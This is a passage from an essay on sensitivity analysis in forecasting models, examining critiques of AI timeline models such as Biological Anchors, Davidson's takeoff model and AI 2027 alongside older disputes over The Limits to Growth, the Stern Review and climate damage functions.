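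It helps to write down the expected response before running the model. Someone who thinks the model extends a trend would expect halving AI's abilities to delay the result by at least one doubling at the current pace, or 4.5 months. A delay of only 1.7 months is a reason to read the equation, even though neither number looks alarming. Extreme values such as 15 nanoseconds make the problem easier to see, but the forecaster can then reply, with some justification, that the model wasn't built for such inputs.

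The next step is to change any other inputs that the forecaster would change if the starting point were different. In AI 2027, that input is the initial doubling time. When the starting point and the doubling time change together, the response is no longer flat, which shows that the problem was how the code treated the inputs, not the idea of superexponential growth. If the response had stayed flat, the critics' charge would have been much harder to answer.

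Within realistic limits, the starting horizon matters only moderately. titotal thought the authors should have given it a range, and they replied that this would have had little effect. On the shifted curve, a start of 7.5 minutes reaches a one-month horizon in 33 months and a start of 30 minutes reaches it in 24, compared with 28 in the base case. AI's help with research would shrink those differences further, so the authors were right about this. Changing a from 5% to 20% moves the same date from 34 months to 20, and METR has measured the starting horizon far better than anyone has measured a.

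## Forecasts from computing power: one decisive input, and inputs that move together

Nobody had measured time horizons in 2020, so forecasters needed another trend to extend. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used computing power. Her Biological Anchors report estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model gave roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. When Scott Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), most estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Alexander thought the model had got nearly everything right except the date, which was about twenty years too late.

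### How the model reaches 2050

The model compares how much computing power transformative AI needs with how much somebody can afford. It measures both in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ of them.

Nobody knew how many FLOP transformative AI would take, so Cotra used six estimates from biology, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs during childhood. The evolution anchor is the computation that all nervous systems performed between the first animals with neurons and the first humans. For the three neural network anchors, she started from the computing power of a brain, worked out how large a comparable network would be, and estimated how much data it would need. These three differ in how long the AI has to act before it learns whether it did well, which is an instant for predicting the next word and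 much longer for carrying out a plan. The genome anchor is similar, but the size of the network is based on the human genome.

According to a summary by Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of the probability across these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) points out that the resulting distribution gives a non-negligible probability to every value from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, a range of 26 orders of magnitude.

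These requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms need fewer FLOP for the same result, so the model credits a project with effective compute:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020

The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below that year's effective compute. If effective compute grows by a constant factor G each year, the wait for any one requirement is

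years = log₁₀(FLOP needed ÷ FLOP affordable now) ÷ log₁₀(G)

This is the small doubling model again, with orders of magnitude instead of doublings. If AI needs twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, the wait is 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years. In Cotra's model, growth eventually slows because spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever, so her median is later than this simple calculation gives.

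Cotra called the report a draft and warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well".

### The hardware objection, and a misread result

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly restated its assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. With enough hardware progress, somebody will eventually be able to afford even the computation needed to simulate evolution. The model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 was 78% with Cotra's hardware forecast, 52% with a much smaller hardware improvement, and 34% with no improvement.

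The programmer Dan Luu repeated these figures in an essay on the poor record of futurists, and concluded that the model produced nonsense. In Luu's version, a 144-fold improvement in hardware gave 34%, a further 6-fold improvement raised this to 52%, and a further 10,000-fold improvement raised it only to 78%. It would be very odd for a 6-fold improvement to add 18 percentage points and a 10,000-fold improvement only 26.

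But Luu had put the first figure in the wrong place. In a LessWrong thread, a commenter who disclosed being married to Cotra went back to nostalgebraist's post and found that the 34% belonged to no improvement at all, not to a 144-fold one. With that corrected, the figures look like this:

| Improvement in FLOP per dollar | Chance by 2100 | Points gained per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | |
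| 864-fold | 52% | 6 |
| 86,400-fold | 66% | 7 |
| 8.6-million-fold (Cotra's forecast) | 78% | 6 |

The response is now almost even, as expected from a distribution spread over more than twenty orders of magnitude. In Luu's version, the first step gained 23 points per factor of ten and the later steps gained six or seven. Luu corrected the essay and called the error fairly major, but maintained that it didn't affect the conclusion.

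Anyone can do the division in the last column without running the model. A step that doesn't fit the others may come from a fault in the model or a mistake by the tester, and the tester's mistake is worth ruling out first. Luu's mistake also spread easily because the figures came third-hand. Rerunning the model with a 144-fold improvement would have exposed the mistake immediately.

Nostalgebraist's point is still partly right after the correction. Hardware is a major input to the 2100 figure and can move it by 44 points, and Luu was right that Cotra was no expert on semiconductors. But a shift that large takes a change of nearly seven orders of magnitude, and even infinitely cheap computing raises the figure only to 88%, close to the 90% that Cotra had given the anchors. The same change of nearly seven orders of magnitude has much less effect on the chance of transformative AI within ten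 or twenty years, so hardware matters less to a claim about 2036.

Cotra's near-term hardware forecast also held up well. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, an improvement of about 32% a year. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* called this too optimistic because prices had recently been halving only about every 3.5 years, and it put the chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic at about 80%. Epoch AI later estimated that AI hardware was improving by 35% a year or more. Someone replying to the comment had already suggested that chips designed for AI could improve faster than computers in general.

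### The input Cotra had studied least

The larger error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this component than on any of the model's other three main components.

Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it matched AlexNet, the 2012 model. The newest needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. An older study of six fields of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

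Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers can work directly on an image benchmark but couldn't practise on a transformative AI that didn't exist yet. A 16-month halving time is an efficiency gain of 68% a year, and Cotra's forecast was a gain of about 30%. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms for the most advanced AI were becoming three times as efficient every year, a gain of 200%. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between her forecast and Epoch AI's estimate, and the image-recognition data account for the rest.

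Alexander says those data were misleading because matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. There was much more left to improve at the frontier of AI. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task.

By Alexander's figures, the forecast implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Excluding algorithmic gains, the forecast had physical computing power growing about 2.8-fold a year, and it actually grew about 3.6-fold. The table shows how much each correction matters if AI has twelve orders of magnitude to go, roughly the distance Alexander has in mind.

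| What is corrected | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6× | 22 |
| Physical computing power | 4.7× | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting only the forecast of algorithmic progress removes nine of the ten excess years. Nostalgebraist had come close to finding this. The 34% that remains without any hardware gains depends on the algorithmic forecast, and nostalgebraist quoted Cotra's admission about that forecast, but only as an aside in an argument about hardware.

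The threefold figure is uncertain because algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than the number of chips in a data centre. Some gains come from tuning one model and don't carry over to the next, while others appear only at large scale, so the true rate could be lower or higher.

### Crox's update, and Alexander's account of it

Alexander took these growth figures from work on a successor to Cotra's model. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that keeps the compute requirement but adds feedback. In the model, as AI takes over some tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and investors spend much more on it because they notice its value. The model forecasts full economic automation, the point when AI can profitably do every task that people did in 2020. With Davidson's central inputs, this happens in about 2040.

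John Crox updated the model in February 2025 and moved full automation to around 2030. Alexander writes as if new growth figures had been enough to do this. Crox in fact made two changes, and ran the model with each of them separately:

| Change | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| A lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

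The headline forecast of 2030 averages three scenarios that Crox worked out partly by hand, including a slowdown in the growth of computing power. His central case gives 2027 or 2028, the conservative case about 2035, and the aggressive case the end of 2026.

The lower requirement rests on Crox's estimate that the best AI of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could do 2.5% of the work of AI research. He kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to full automation takes six orders of magnitude more compute, and got a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox said the 2.5% figure was hard to ground in data, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. He also had to estimate the size of two of the AI systems from the prices their makers charged.

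The growth figures bring the date forward by about five years if applied before the lower requirement and by about three if applied after it. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley effects do, attributes four of the eleven years to the growth figures and seven to the lower requirement. Crox calls the split roughly half and half, which slightly overstates the growth figures' share. By either split, at least about half of the update depends on how much of a researcher's job AI could do in 2024, which Epoch AI's growth data don't measure.

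The two accounts also give different growth figures. Crox says that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's model, while Alexander gives 10.7-fold and 3.6-fold. For actual growth, both use a threefold gain from algorithms but different figures for physical computing power. Crox uses the low end of Epoch AI's estimate that the total was growing four- to fivefold a year, while Alexander multiplies separate trends to get 3.6-fold. Multiplying Crox's own figures for spending and hardware prices gives between 3.4-fold and 4-fold, so the gap between 10.7 and 12 is a known mismatch in the data rather than a disagreement about AI.

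The forecast figures differ because they describe different things. Alexander gives one number for both Cotra and Davidson. Crox gives the growth produced by the starting settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which physical computing power grows about 1.9-fold a year and algorithms improve by about a quarter. Slow gains in hardware make up most of the rest. Crox's pair, 2.5 and 12, is therefore the right one for his update. It also makes the original look worse, because effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, grew 2.7 times as fast as Davidson's settings implied, compared with 1.9 times on Alexander's figures.

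### Would a formal analysis have caught it?

Cotra tested her inputs and gave readers a spreadsheet in which they could change them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, recalls changing each input to what he believed and getting a median of about 2030. But Cotra entered the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress as single numbers, so the final distribution did not reflect uncertainty about them. Alexander, following a critique by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that if these inputs had been distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified them as crucial.

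A rough calculation suggests that uncertainty about the distance matters far more than uncertainty about algorithmic progress. It assumes that in 2020 AI was between 5 and 20 orders of magnitude short of the computing power it needed, an 80% range that is a modest reading of Cotra's distribution. It also assumes algorithmic halving times of 13 to 36 months, the range in the studies she cited, and 2.8-fold annual growth in physical computing power. As in the small doubling model, the variances of the logs of the distance and the growth rate add. The distance accounts for 96% of the variance in the log of the wait, and algorithmic progress for 4%.

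An analyst who saw those shares would have told Cotra to keep working on the anchors. The distance was so uncertain that widening the range for algorithmic progress to include the threefold yearly gain raises that input's share only to about 13%. Cotra's estimate of the distance has been reasonable so far, but the estimate of algorithmic progress, which had a small share, was wrong by far more than its range allowed.

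A simple sweep would have been more useful here, because it would have shown that tripling efficiency every year, instead of improving it by 30%, shortens a 22-year wait by nine years. Someone would still have had to think of trying a value that high. There was little evidence for doing so in 2020, but Cotra had said that she had done little research on the subject, which was a good reason to try extreme values.

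Making the inputs uncertain would also have changed the forecast. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argued that doing so, together with slower hardware progress, would widen the forecast's distribution and shift it later. A reply pointed out that extra uncertainty also adds probability to early dates, and so should raise the chance of transformative AI by 2030. The reply was more useful, since by Alexander's reckoning Cotra's tests had left less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the median forecast of 2026.

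### Objections to the method itself

Some critics thought that no choice of inputs could make the model reliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a dialogue with imaginary forecasters, including one who stands for Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to the amount an AI needs. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. On this view, averaging estimates from several anchors doesn't help, because none of them shows how much computation an AI needs.

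Yudkowsky also argued that the error had a predictable direction. Researchers look for methods that need less computing power and rarely forget the ones they have, so an estimate of the computing power required will tend to be too high if it is based on the best method known today. When the imaginary forecaster replies that the model already allows for algorithmic progress, with the requirement halving every two to three years, Yudkowsky's character jokes about "tunable underdetermined parameters" that let the model produce a forecast of thirty years. The joke implies something about motive that the dialogue doesn't establish, but Yudkowsky picked out the right input.

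Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates but had not, so far, been right about the reason. Yudkowsky expected some new approach that effective compute couldn't describe, whereas progress mostly followed the familiar measures, but faster.

A reply to Alexander on LessWrong disputes this. It estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less than ten times the computing power of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent progress came from letting models compute for longer while they answer, which a forecast of training compute leaves out. A commenter defended Cotra, arguing that this extra computation soon costs more than hiring people, so it gives a one-time boost without changing the long-run trend.

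Both sides can fit the same facts to their view because "algorithmic progress" is a flexible category. If a new technique gets more out of the same chips, they can always call it a gain in efficiency and adjust the rate afterwards. That keeps the equation true, but this one input then includes every unforeseen invention, and a trend in image recognition was a weak basis for forecasting those.

The same reply objected to the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. Alexander had defended the anchors by noting that the extreme ones cancel out, so the median barely changes if only the most plausible is kept, a brain-sized network that has to plan over hours or days. The reply compares this forecast to an economist's growth forecast that includes both the Second Coming and the arrival of generous aliens. The two might cancel, but a finance minister would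 still wonder about the rest of the forecast. If dropping an anchor leaves the median unchanged, the median doesn't depend on that anchor. This is less reassuring about the early and late ends of the distribution, which do depend on the extreme anchors, or about whether the middle anchor is any good.

Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms but thought the critics had misunderstood the model's purpose. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats the model as a way of setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. He reasons that once somebody can afford to build it by brute force, somebody will probably have built it by that method or a cheaper one. The date when brute force becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper limit, and a new approach to AI would only make the true date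 earlier. Yudkowsky answered that this argument works only if brute force would succeed at all, and he thought it probably wouldn't.

Read as a limit, the model didn't fail when opinion moved to earlier dates. But a limit of 2050 is of little use to someone deciding what to do before 2035, and it depends on algorithmic progress just as much as a median does. Cotra also thought the report's estimates might be too late because of cheaper routes and too early because of other obstacles, such as a shortage of data or the time needed for testing, and she settled on treating them as a rough central estimate rather than purely as a bound.

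### Making hard tasks harder brings easy ones forward

A critic on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, read the code for Davidson's model and found a different problem. The user enters the compute needed for full automation, called "top" in the code, and the "gap", which is the ratio between top and the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks. Davidson's central values are 10³⁶ FLOP for top and 10⁴ for the gap, so automating 20% of tasks takes 10³² FLOP.

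Now suppose someone learns that the hardest tasks need much more computing power than they thought, but has no reason to revise their estimate for the easier ones. They might have decided that language models can handle the first fifth of tasks, and that the rest will take reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. That can take far more computing power. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar was about the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model but took some 10,000 times as much to train. So they raise the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹, and widen the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷ to keep the 20% level at 10³².

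AI automates 6% of tasks about 2.5 years sooner, although one would expect the timing of early automation to stay the same. In the model, investors take notice and start investing heavily at this point, so its timing affects everything that follows.

The code causes this by calculating every level of automation from the same two inputs. It defines a "unit" as the seventh root of the gap, and divides the top requirement by powers of it. The critic wrote an alternative that gives almost exactly the same values for Davidson's central inputs but ties the levels below 20% to the 20% level:

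| Share of tasks | Davidson's code | Critic's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | top |
| 50% | top ÷ unit⁴ | 0.00508 × top + 0.99492 × (top ÷ gap) |
| 20% | top ÷ unit⁷ | top ÷ gap |
| 10% | top ÷ unit^8.5 | 0.13895 × (top ÷ gap) |
| 5% | top ÷ unit^9.5 | 0.0372759 × (top ÷ gap) |
| 0% | top ÷ unit^10.5 | 0.01 × (top ÷ gap) |

In Davidson's code, the 5% level equals the 20% level divided by unit^2.5, where unit⁷ is the gap. If the gap widens while the 20% level stays fixed, the unit grows and the 5% level falls. The next table gives each requirement as a power of ten, before and after the change.

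| Share of tasks | Before, either version | After, Davidson's code | After, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| 0% | 30.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |

The code interpolates linearly between these levels on the logarithmic scale, which puts the 6% level at 10^30.7 FLOP before the change and 10^29.7 after it, a tenfold reduction. When effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, which accounts for the whole shift.

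The link also matters when the gap shrinks. Suppose a new method takes AI from doing 20% of tasks to doing 100% with almost no extra computing power. The requirement for full automation falls to 10³² and the gap to about 1. Davidson's code then raises the requirement for 6% to 10³² as well, so investors wake up three years later and full automation comes only a little over a year sooner. With the alternative, investors wake up when they did before and full automation comes 3.4 years sooner.

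The critic doesn't claim that the alternative is correct. In that version, the spacing of tasks above 20% is independent of the spacing below it. Davidson objected that if tasks are bunched in one range, they are probably more bunched in the other. That seems reasonable, but Davidson's code turns this probable link into a fixed rule. Davidson had chosen the shape partly for convenience and expected the real distance between 1% and 20% to be larger than the one in the code.

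Varying either input alone wouldn't have revealed the rule. Raising only the requirement makes every level proportionally harder, and widening only the gap makes every level below 100% easier. Both results look sensible. The odd behaviour appears only when someone changes both inputs together to express a particular belief, which is how people with real opinions about AI would use the model.

### Inputs that are independent only in the model

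The code links levels of automation that may be separate in reality, and it also has separate settings for things that probably move together.

Davidson concluded from the model that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower passage from 20% to 100% automation means full automation arrives earlier. This follows from the equations. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed and the gap between it and the requirement for 20% widens, AI reaches 20% sooner, so it starts helping with research and attracting money sooner. The critic accepts the derivation but denies that it shows anything about the world.

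Someone might believe in a wide gap because they think companies will struggle to fit AI into complicated jobs. The same struggle would make AI a poorer substitute for human researchers and reduce demand for systems that are expensive to run. The critic therefore widened the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷, lowered the setting for how easily AI can replace human labour in research from −0.5 to −1.25, and switched off an option that lets extra computing power at run time make up for less training. The compute needed to train AI for full automation stayed the same. With these changes, full automation arrived later, which is the opposite of Davidson's lesson.

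Those settings are no better supported than Davidson's, but they show that the direction of the effect depends on what else changes. Varying one input at a time assumes that the others stay fixed. The standard Sobol calculation also ignores links between inputs, because it draws each one independently. AI 2027's starting horizon and doubling time had the same problem, but the authors agreed on how those two should move together. In Davidson's model, people can also disagree about how the inputs should move together.

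Crox's update gives another example. In his interactive model, Davidson fixed the scale at the top, so narrowing the gap means AI can do fewer tasks on the way to full automation, which delays it. In the aggressive scenario, Crox fixed the scale at the bottom, using what AI could do in 2024, so narrowing the gap lowers the requirement for full automation and brings full automation forward. Anyone who reports that a forecast is sensitive to the gap has to say which end was fixed, or readers can't tell whether a narrower gap means an earlier date or a later one.

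The hardest case is an input that depends on the answer. Automation may create new jobs that AI can't do, so AI that can perform every task from 2020 might still fall short of full automation. Davidson suggested that users who expect this should include the new tasks in the compute requirement. But the number of new tasks depends on how long automation takes, and there may be many more over thirty years than over three. Users would therefore need to know roughly when full automation will arrive before they could enter the compute requirement, which the model uses to calculate that date.

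One remedy is to ask what evidence would justify changing an input and which other inputs that evidence would affect, and then to change them together. Another is to build the model from quantities that people can judge separately, such as the compute needed for 5%, 20% and 100% automation, so that revising one doesn't alter the others unnoticed. Both remedies make the analysis slower and more dependent on judgment, since we have no past cases of full automation to estimate the correlations from.

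## The same accusation in world modelling, climate economics and econometrics

Critics accused modellers of building in their answers long before the Biological Anchors and AI 2027 models existed. Four older disputes are worth studying because they have run longer and concern different kinds of choices. Some of these choices were numbers that somebody could in principle have measured, while others were premises, such as a view of what we owe to future generations or a theory of how criminals respond to punishment. A modeller who can defend such a premise without mentioning the result hasn't necessarily tuned the model to produce it, even if the premise decides the answer.

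### The Limits to Growth and technical progress

In 1972, a team at MIT published *The Limits to Growth*, a book about the future of the world economy that has sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*. Its scenarios came from World3, a computer model that grew out of an earlier one by the engineer Jay Forrester. World3 follows about 150 quantities, chiefly population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources, and calculates each period's values from the last:

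Y(t) = F(Y(t − 1), Z(t), β)

Y is the list of quantities, Z stands for outside influences and β for the parameters.

In the typical run, population and industry grow exponentially and then collapse. The authors wrote that this conclusion held "under all the assumptions we have tested so far". In the baseline run of their 1992 update, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and ends the century at about 5% of that level. Population grows until about 2035, then falls by more than half.

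The Yale economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's model first, in *World dynamics* (Nordhaus, 1973), a paper subtitled "measurement without data". He complained that Forrester had assumed the model's relationships instead of estimating them. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics* that Nordhaus had compared single equations with data in which everything else was changing too. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the relationships were assumed.

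A more damaging criticism concerned how the model treats technology. When Nordhaus reviewed the updated book in *Lethal Model 2* (1992), he had to work out the model's equations from a computer program that the authors supplied, because their published writings didn't describe them. The update made seven changes to reflect twenty years of new knowledge. One reduced the resources needed per unit of output, since industry had become more efficient. But it shifted a fixed curve only once, so the baseline accounted for past progress without letting it continue.

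A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the world has 250 years' supply of some resource at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate g. The supply then lasts

T = ln(1 + 250g) ÷ g

years. The table starts from growth of 3% a year, in step with the economy.

| Change | Supply lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 71 years |
| Twice as much of the resource | 92 years |
| Use per unit of output falls by 2% a year | 125 years |
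| Use per unit of output falls by 3% a year | 250 years |
| Use per unit of output falls by 4% a year | For ever |

Doubling the stock, which is the sort of change a sweep would make, adds only 21 years. Continuing progress can remove the limit altogether. In the last row, use shrinks by 1% a year, so all future use adds up to only 100 years' supply at today's rate.

A group at the University of Sussex made this argument by rerunning the MIT model for *Models of Doom*. American Scientist considers this the most carefully argued rebuttal. According to *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025), the group held that enough social and technical progress could overcome any natural limit, or at least keep delaying it.

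How much progress is enough? Nordhaus offered a much smaller growth model from which one can work this out. With rough present-day values, output is

Y = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

where H is the level of technology, L is labour, R is the flow of natural resources, T is land and K is capital. Suppose that land is fixed, capital grows in step with output, labour grows with population at n a year, and resource use shrinks by μ a year. If technology improves at h a year, output per person grows at

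(h − 0.2n − 0.1μ) ÷ 0.8

With population growing by 1% a year and resource use shrinking by 0.5%, living standards rise as long as technology improves by more than 0.25% a year, a modest rate by the standards of the last century. But the calculation keeps the exponents constant, which means labour and capital can replace resources as easily when resources are scarce as when they are plentiful. Nordhaus notes that if resources are harder to replace than this, the exponent on the slowest-growing input rises over time towards 1. If it reached 1, technology would have to improve by more than 1.5% a year.

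The economists' optimism therefore also depended on a premise. They defended it by arguing that when a resource runs short its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, adds that the real prices of most resources had fallen over the previous forty years. The MIT team's premise, that a finite planet sets limits that technology cannot keep pushing back, also predated the model. Neither side needed to adjust a parameter to get its answer, because both had built the answer to the main question into the form of their equations.

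The team's claim of robustness was easier to fault. P. J. Vermeulen and D. C. J. de Jongh reported in 1976 that World3 was very sensitive to small changes in its parameters. By 1992, the team said only that overshoot and collapse was "by far the most frequent outcome" in thousands of runs, and that frequency depends on which runs they chose to try. They also published scenarios without a collapse, so the model could give other answers, but *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* argues that every such scenario required coordinated worldwide control of population, capital and pollution.

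Data have not ended the dispute. According to an article on Resilience, Graham Turner in the 2010s and Gaya Herrington in the early 2020s both found that the original "standard run" fitted the record well. But industrial output in that run starts to fall only in the mid-2020s, and population in the mid-2030s, so the comparisons cover decades of growth, which the critics also expected. The 1992 baseline included a prediction that could be tested sooner, and it failed, since food production per person has risen since 1994. Obsant's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* reports that another team has since recalibrated World3 to recent data. Those data are therefore no longer a fair test of the model.

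### The Stern Review and the value of the future

In 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern concluded in a review for the British government that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world GDP every year, forever, while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1%. Many economists thought the 5% figure came mainly from his discount rate, the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down future costs to compare them with present ones.

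Economists often set this rate with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts the future only because it comes later. The second accounts for future people being richer. Consumption per person grows at g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

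| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth of consumption, g | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate, r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years | $249,000 | $4,700 |

Nordhaus's inputs come from the version of his climate model he was using at the time. They make the same damage worth 53 times less, whatever one assumes about the climate.

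The economist John Quiggin wrote in a December 2006 blog post, *Sensitivity analysis*, that varying the inputs quickly shows pure time preference to be the crucial one. A reader commented that η also matters, and that a value of 3 might justify waiting a generation before acting. With η at 3 and Stern's other inputs, the discount rate is 4% and the million dollars of damage is worth $20,000.

Replacing Stern's inputs with Nordhaus's one at a time supports both of them. The discount rate rises from 1.4% to 2.8% with Nordhaus's rate of pure time preference (δ), to 2.7% with his η and to 2.1% with his growth rate (g). Changing δ alone therefore has slightly the largest effect. The three increases total 3.4 percentage points, less than the full gap of 4.1, because the formula multiplies η by g. Averaged over every order in which the inputs can be replaced, δ accounts for 1.4 points of the gap,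 η for about 1.7 and g for about 1. Most of the disagreement therefore came from η and g, which received less attention than δ.

Stern's δ is the clearest example of an ethical premise in any of these disputes, whereas growth is a forecast that will turn out right or wrong. Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their welfare for less. He set δ at 0.1% a year, rather than zero, to allow for the possibility that nobody will be alive, which implies roughly a 10% chance of extinction per century. Ramsey had called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in 1928, so nobody invented the view to justify cutting carbon emissions.

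We can't check an ethical premise against data, but we can apply it to other decisions and see whether its supporters accept the results. The economist Partha Dasgupta did this with Stern's inputs. In a simple economy where capital earns a return of R and investment is the only source of growth, the best share of income to save is

(R − δ) ÷ (ηR)

At a return of 4%, Stern's values imply that the present generation should save 97.5% of its income, which almost nobody believes. Raising η from 1 to 2 lowers the share to 49%. Allowing for technical progress lowers it further, because future people will then be richer whether or not we save. Mityakov and Rühl (2009) made the related complaint that near-zero time preference discriminates against people alive today. Dasgupta's test counts more against Stern's η than against his δ, because raising η removes much of the problem while still treating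 generations equally.

Nordhaus instead chose δ and η together so that the discount rate matched returns in financial markets. One observed return can't determine two inputs. At 2% growth, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7 also give 5.5%, so someone can share Stern's view of future generations and still use Nordhaus's discount rate. Nordhaus openly tuned δ and η to market data rather than to a climate policy. Even so, we need an ethical argument to show that market returns should settle what we owe to people who aren't yet born and can't trade.

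Stern's team later published an annex that varied the discounting inputs and the assumptions about damage, and argued that the case for strong action still held. Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres disagreed in a 2010 paper, *Sensitivity analysis didn't help*. They found that Stern's side and its critics had both varied inputs one at a time, so neither side's analysis could support its conclusions.

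A joint analysis would have been better for growth, warming and damage, but it isn't clear what it would mean to draw δ at random. If an analyst gives Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates equal weight, the million dollars of damage is worth $127,000 on average, the same as at a single rate of 2.1%. Stern would consider $127,000 too low and Nordhaus far too high, and no research could narrow the range. It would be more useful to vary the factual inputs together and report a separate result for each ethical view, so that readers can find the one that matches theirs.

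### Pindyck and the social cost of carbon

Nordhaus's climate model is an integrated assessment model, which combines a simple model of the climate with a simple model of the economy. Governments use such models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck made the most general version of the charge against them. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he answered the question of what the models tell us with "Very little", and argued that a modeller can use them to get almost any result.

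In the later paper, Pindyck supports this with published estimates. Nordhaus estimated $11 a ton in 2011, Stern's recommended policies implied more than $200, and a US government working group arrived at about $33, later updated to $39. These figures came from different models, but Pindyck attributes most of the difference to the discount rate, because the costs of cutting emissions start now and most of the benefits come decades later. He argues that you hardly need the model if you know the rate.

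The models also need a damage function, which gives the economic loss from each degree of warming. In Nordhaus's model, warming of T degrees multiplies GDP by

L(T) = 1 ÷ (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

Pindyck says that no theory or data support this equation or the values of π₁ and π₂. Economists have studied the effects of small, short-lived changes in the weather, but nobody has observed an economy decades after 5°C of warming. He suggests replacing T² with T³, which would be no more arbitrary. In the next table, both versions omit the π₁ term and are set to give an illustrative loss of 3% of GDP at 3°C.

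| Warming | Loss with T² | Loss with T³ |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 3°C | 3% | 3% |
| 4°C | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| 6°C | 11% | 20% |

A modeller can have a moral reason for choosing a particular discount rate, such as counting future people equally, but not for choosing a square over a cube in the damage function. The damage function is a factual claim without evidence, and a modeller could pick whichever exponent gives a larger number without anyone noticing.

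Pindyck rejects several defences that other economists might offer. One is that a Monte Carlo simulation can handle the uncertainty. He replies that the input distributions would be arbitrary too. He had earlier tried three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, and they implied very different amounts that people should pay to avoid it. Another defence is that experts have models in their heads anyway, so it's better to write them down. Pindyck accepts that written models help people reason, but objects that a large computer model makes guesses look scientific, as he thinks happened with *The Limits to Growth*.

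He would replace the models with a short calculation based on expert opinion about catastrophes. His example gives a 20% chance of losing 10% of GDP in fifty years, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing half. The expected loss is

0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.5%

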